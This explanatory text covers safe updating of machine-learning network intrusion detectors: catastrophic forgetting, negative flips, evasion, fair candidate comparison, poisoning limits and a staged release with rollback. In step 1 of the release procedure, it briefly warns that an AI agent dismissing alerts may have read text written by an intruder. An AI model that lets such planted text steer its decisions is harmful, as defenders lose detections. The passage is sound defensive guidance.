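*Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* tested what happens when an old attack returns. The data came from an optical-fibre test network, not internet traffic, and the attacks disturbed the light signal itself. A small neural network updated itself after every batch of 100 measurements while six attacks appeared one after another, then all six again. Its accuracy dropped each time an attack returned, even though it had learned that attack before. A model that never updated still recognised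 the attack it was first trained on but could not adapt to the others.

The researchers then added a rule that whenever accuracy on a batch fell below 90%, they would replace some of its harmless measurements with stored examples of the attack until half the batch was malicious. On average, the model returned to its usual accuracy 13.5 batches sooner. Adding the rule to a deeper network cut the time that network took to reach 95% balanced accuracy by 37%.

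This rule repairs forgetting only after the detector has started to miss the attack, and it needs correct labels for every batch. On the invented network, a few dozen missed flows a day would never trigger the rule, so including old attacks in every update is safer.

Another option is to keep an old model running beside the new one and raise an alert when either flags a flow. This preserves the old model's detections, but the false alarms add up. Two models with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% each would produce between 1,000 and 2,000 false alerts a day on the invented network, depending on how much their false alarms overlap.

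### Negative flips

A model can get better on average and still lose particular detections. A negative flip is an input that the old model classified correctly and the updated one gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, show how the two are related to accuracy:

loss of accuracy = negative flip rate − positive flip rate

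An update that newly misclassifies 1% of samples (negative flips) and corrects 3% (positive flips) raises accuracy by two points, and so does one that newly misclassifies 10% and corrects 12%. If the negative flips are all malware, the second update lets through ten times as many attacks that the old model caught. In tests on Android apps, up to 3% to 6% of the malware that a detector had caught got past it after an update, even when the training method had prevented forgetting on average.

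An update is most likely to flip the classification of inputs near the decision boundary, because even a small shift in the boundary can change it. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) found that adding new classes to an image classifier can reduce the distance between the old classes and the boundary. An operator can list the past attacks that score just above the threshold and check them first after each update.

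Evasion adds another kind of flip, in which an attacker could not disguise an input from the old model with any change up to a given size, but can disguise it from the new one. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) compared seven published image classifiers for these flips, using 2,000 small pictures and fresh attacks against each model. Even when the new model was more robust on average, about 2% to 6% of the pictures became newly vulnerable.

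In one of these updates, the share of pictures that the attack could get misclassified fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, because 7.2% of the pictures became safe while 6.3% became vulnerable.

To reduce such flips, they added a regression constraint, which penalises the new model for departing from the old one where the old one was right. ("Regression" is the software engineer's word for something that used to work and no longer does.) Training starts from a replacement model that is already more robust, and then adjusts it to

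minimise the average of [ max over *x*′ of *γL*(*x*′) + *αD*<sub>new</sub>(*x*′) + *βk*(*x*′)*D*<sub>old</sub>(*x*′) ]

- *x*′ is any allowed alteration of a training input.
- *L* is the ordinary training error.
- *D*<sub>new</sub> measures how far the adjusted model's scores are from those of the more robust replacement.
- *D*<sub>old</sub> measures how far they are from those of the old model.
- *k* is 1 if the old model classifies *x*′ correctly, and otherwise 0.
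- *α*, *β* and *γ* set the balance between the three terms and add up to 1.

The last term applies only where the old model was right, so the new one can correct the old one's mistakes. Angioni and colleagues also prove that a model trained under such a constraint can still approach the best model that satisfies it as the training data grow. The proof assumes that all the data come from one unchanging source, an assumption that drifting traffic violates.

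The measured benefit was small. Across ten updates, the constraint reduced the share of newly vulnerable pictures by an average of 0.18 percentage points compared with simply swapping the models, and it reduced ordinary negative flips by 1 point. An older method that used a similar penalty but did not train on altered pictures reduced ordinary flips by more, but it increased the share of newly vulnerable pictures by an average of 11 points.

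Ghiani and colleagues used that older method on malware, where it roughly halved the negative flips. An operator who adopts it should also test evasive variants, because the penalty may protect ordinary detections while weakening the model against altered attacks. Angioni and colleagues tested the constraint only on images, so how well it would work on network flows is unknown from their results.

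### Judging the candidate fairly

The team has to test the candidate and the current model on the same flows, and neither model should have trained on them. Otherwise, the comparison can unfairly favour either one. For example, a candidate that detects 97% of attacks in last week's test flows looks better than a current model that detected 92% in a harder month, but the current model might detect 98% of the attacks in last week's flows.

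*Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, the September 2026 study of update policies, used the same traffic for both models. It found that a candidate can still be at a disadvantage because of how the team built it, and examined two causes.

The first was scaling, which determined whether always updating helped or hurt on the ToN-IoT data. Before training, software usually puts features on a common scale by subtracting each feature's average and dividing by its typical spread. When candidates reused the original model's averages and spreads, always deploying them lowered balanced accuracy by 4.95 points compared with never updating. When each candidate computed its own from the same training flows, always deploying them raised it by 1.03 points.

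The amount of training data had a similar effect. The current model had trained on 2,000 flows of each class, harmless and malicious. On traffic that had not changed, replacing it with candidates trained on 512 of each cost 1.70, 0.65 and 0.24 points on the three datasets. With 2,000 of each, the average difference was at most 0.2 points. When the traffic did change, the larger candidates mainly raised fewer false alarms. On UNSW-NB15 the false-alarm rate fell from 31.2% to 27.5%, while the detection rate slipped from 97.9% to 97.5%. (Neither false-alarm rate would be tolerable on a real network.)

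The study also tested a check before deployment. The current model and the candidate both classify 32 freshly labelled flows, half of them malicious, and the candidate replaces the current model only if it gets more of them right. For the small candidates on unchanged port-scan traffic, the check cut the loss from 1.70 points to 0.03. Once the candidates had as much training data as the current model, it had no measurable benefit on average.

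Too much caution can also leave a failing model in place. In one replay of traffic in its original order, the current model was failing badly, and always deploying the candidate raised balanced accuracy by 35.3 points. With the 32-flow check, the gain was 28.8 points. With a much stricter statistical rule, which hardly ever approved a candidate, the gain was 0.9 points.

On a real network, a small random sample of flows would almost never contain an attack, so the most informative flows to label are those on which the two models disagree. If the candidate is right on six of ten such flows, that is weak evidence that it is better, since a fair coin lands heads at least six times in ten about 38% of the time. Nine of ten would be much stronger evidence, because chance alone produces a result at least that good only about 1% of the time.

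The study assumed that nobody had tampered with the training data, the drift alarms or the labelled flows. An intruder who can poison the training data may also be able to influence the flows a team uses for the check, so those flows should come from a different source.

### A release procedure

The study ends with guidance for operators, including monitoring after deployment and the ability to go back to the old model. Its researchers tested the parts separately but never the whole sequence. The procedure below combines their advice with the safeguards against poisoning, forgetting and negative flips, and its parts have also been tested only separately.

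**1. Labels should come only from trusted sources.** Good sources are confirmed incidents, server logs stored on another machine, decoys, analysts' checks and the team's own test network. The absence of an alert should not count as a label. Neither should an AI agent's decision to dismiss an alert, because an intruder may have written some of the text the agent read. The team should record where each label came from so it can remove every label from a source that later proves unreliable.

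**2. Limiting what each source can contribute.** If a training set holds 2,000 harmless flows and no machine may supply more than 1% of them, the infected laptop can add at most 20. An intruder would need ten machines to supply a tenth of the harmless examples. The limit should apply to training weight as well as the number of flows, because a single flow with a weight of 19,900 would exceed 1% of the total weight. A busy mail server will need a higher limit, because too few examples of its traffic would lead to false alarms.

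3. For a fair comparison with the current model, the candidate should compute its own scaling, train on about as many flows as the current model did, and include the stored attacks in its training data.

**4. Tests on a fixed suite of past attacks and evasive variants.** The team runs both models on every attack the organisation has suffered, the variants from its test network and any evasive flows that monitoring has found. It must keep these recordings out of the training data and train on separate recordings of the same attacks. It also runs both models on the same recent harmless traffic to compare their false-alarm rates.

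**5. Apply limits the team wrote down beforehand.** One rule might be that the detection rate for any attack in the suite may fall by no more than two points. The table shows an invented candidate that breaks this rule.

| Attack in the suite | Flows | Current model detects | Candidate detects | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New port scans | 4,000 | 70% | 98% | 10 |
| Web attacks | 2,000 | 90% | 95% | 20 |
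| Password guessing, several attempts per connection | 2,000 | 99% | 99% | 10 |
| Password guessing, one attempt per connection | 1,000 | 96% | 0% | 960 |
| Malware contacting its server, with padding | 1,000 | 92% | 90% | 50 |
| Whole suite | 10,000 | 84.6% | 87.0% | 1,050 |

The candidate detects 2.4 percentage points more of the suite than the current model, mostly because it catches more of the new port scans. But it misses every flow of one kind of password guessing, so an intruder using that kind would set off no alert. The team should reject the candidate, add more training examples of that kind and try again. If detecting the new port scans is urgent, the team can run both models in the meantime and accept the extra false alarms.

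The two-point limit should be measured from the best detection rate recorded so far, not from the previous model's rate. Otherwise, twelve monthly updates could each lose two points and still pass, lowering the detection rate for an attack from 99% to 75% within a year. An attacker could exploit the same gap by slowly poisoning the training data.

**6. The candidate runs beside the current model.** It scores live traffic for about a week, to cover both working days and a weekend, but its alerts go to a separate list and block nothing. Analysts check a sample of the flows on which the two models disagree, and the team counts the alerts the candidate would have added to the queue. The trial cannot reveal attacks that both models miss.

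A longer trial of an updated model gives attackers more time to exploit the current one. If 40 evasive flows a day are getting past the current model, a week's trial lets through another 280. When the updated model fixes a confirmed attack and passes the test suite, a one-day trial may be the better choice, provided the team can undo the release quickly.

**7. Keeping everything needed for a rollback.** A rollback has to restore the previous model together with its threshold and scaling, because the old model would score flows incorrectly with the new scaling. The team should decide in advance what triggers a rollback, such as twice the usual number of false alerts for two days, or a confirmed attack that the old model detects and the new one misses. To find such attacks, the team has to keep scoring traffic with the old model in the background for a few weeks after the release.

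If the cause was poisoning, the team needs to restore an earlier copy of the store as well as the model, and remove everything that came from the suspect source before training a new candidate. Otherwise, the next update would learn from the bad flows still in the store.
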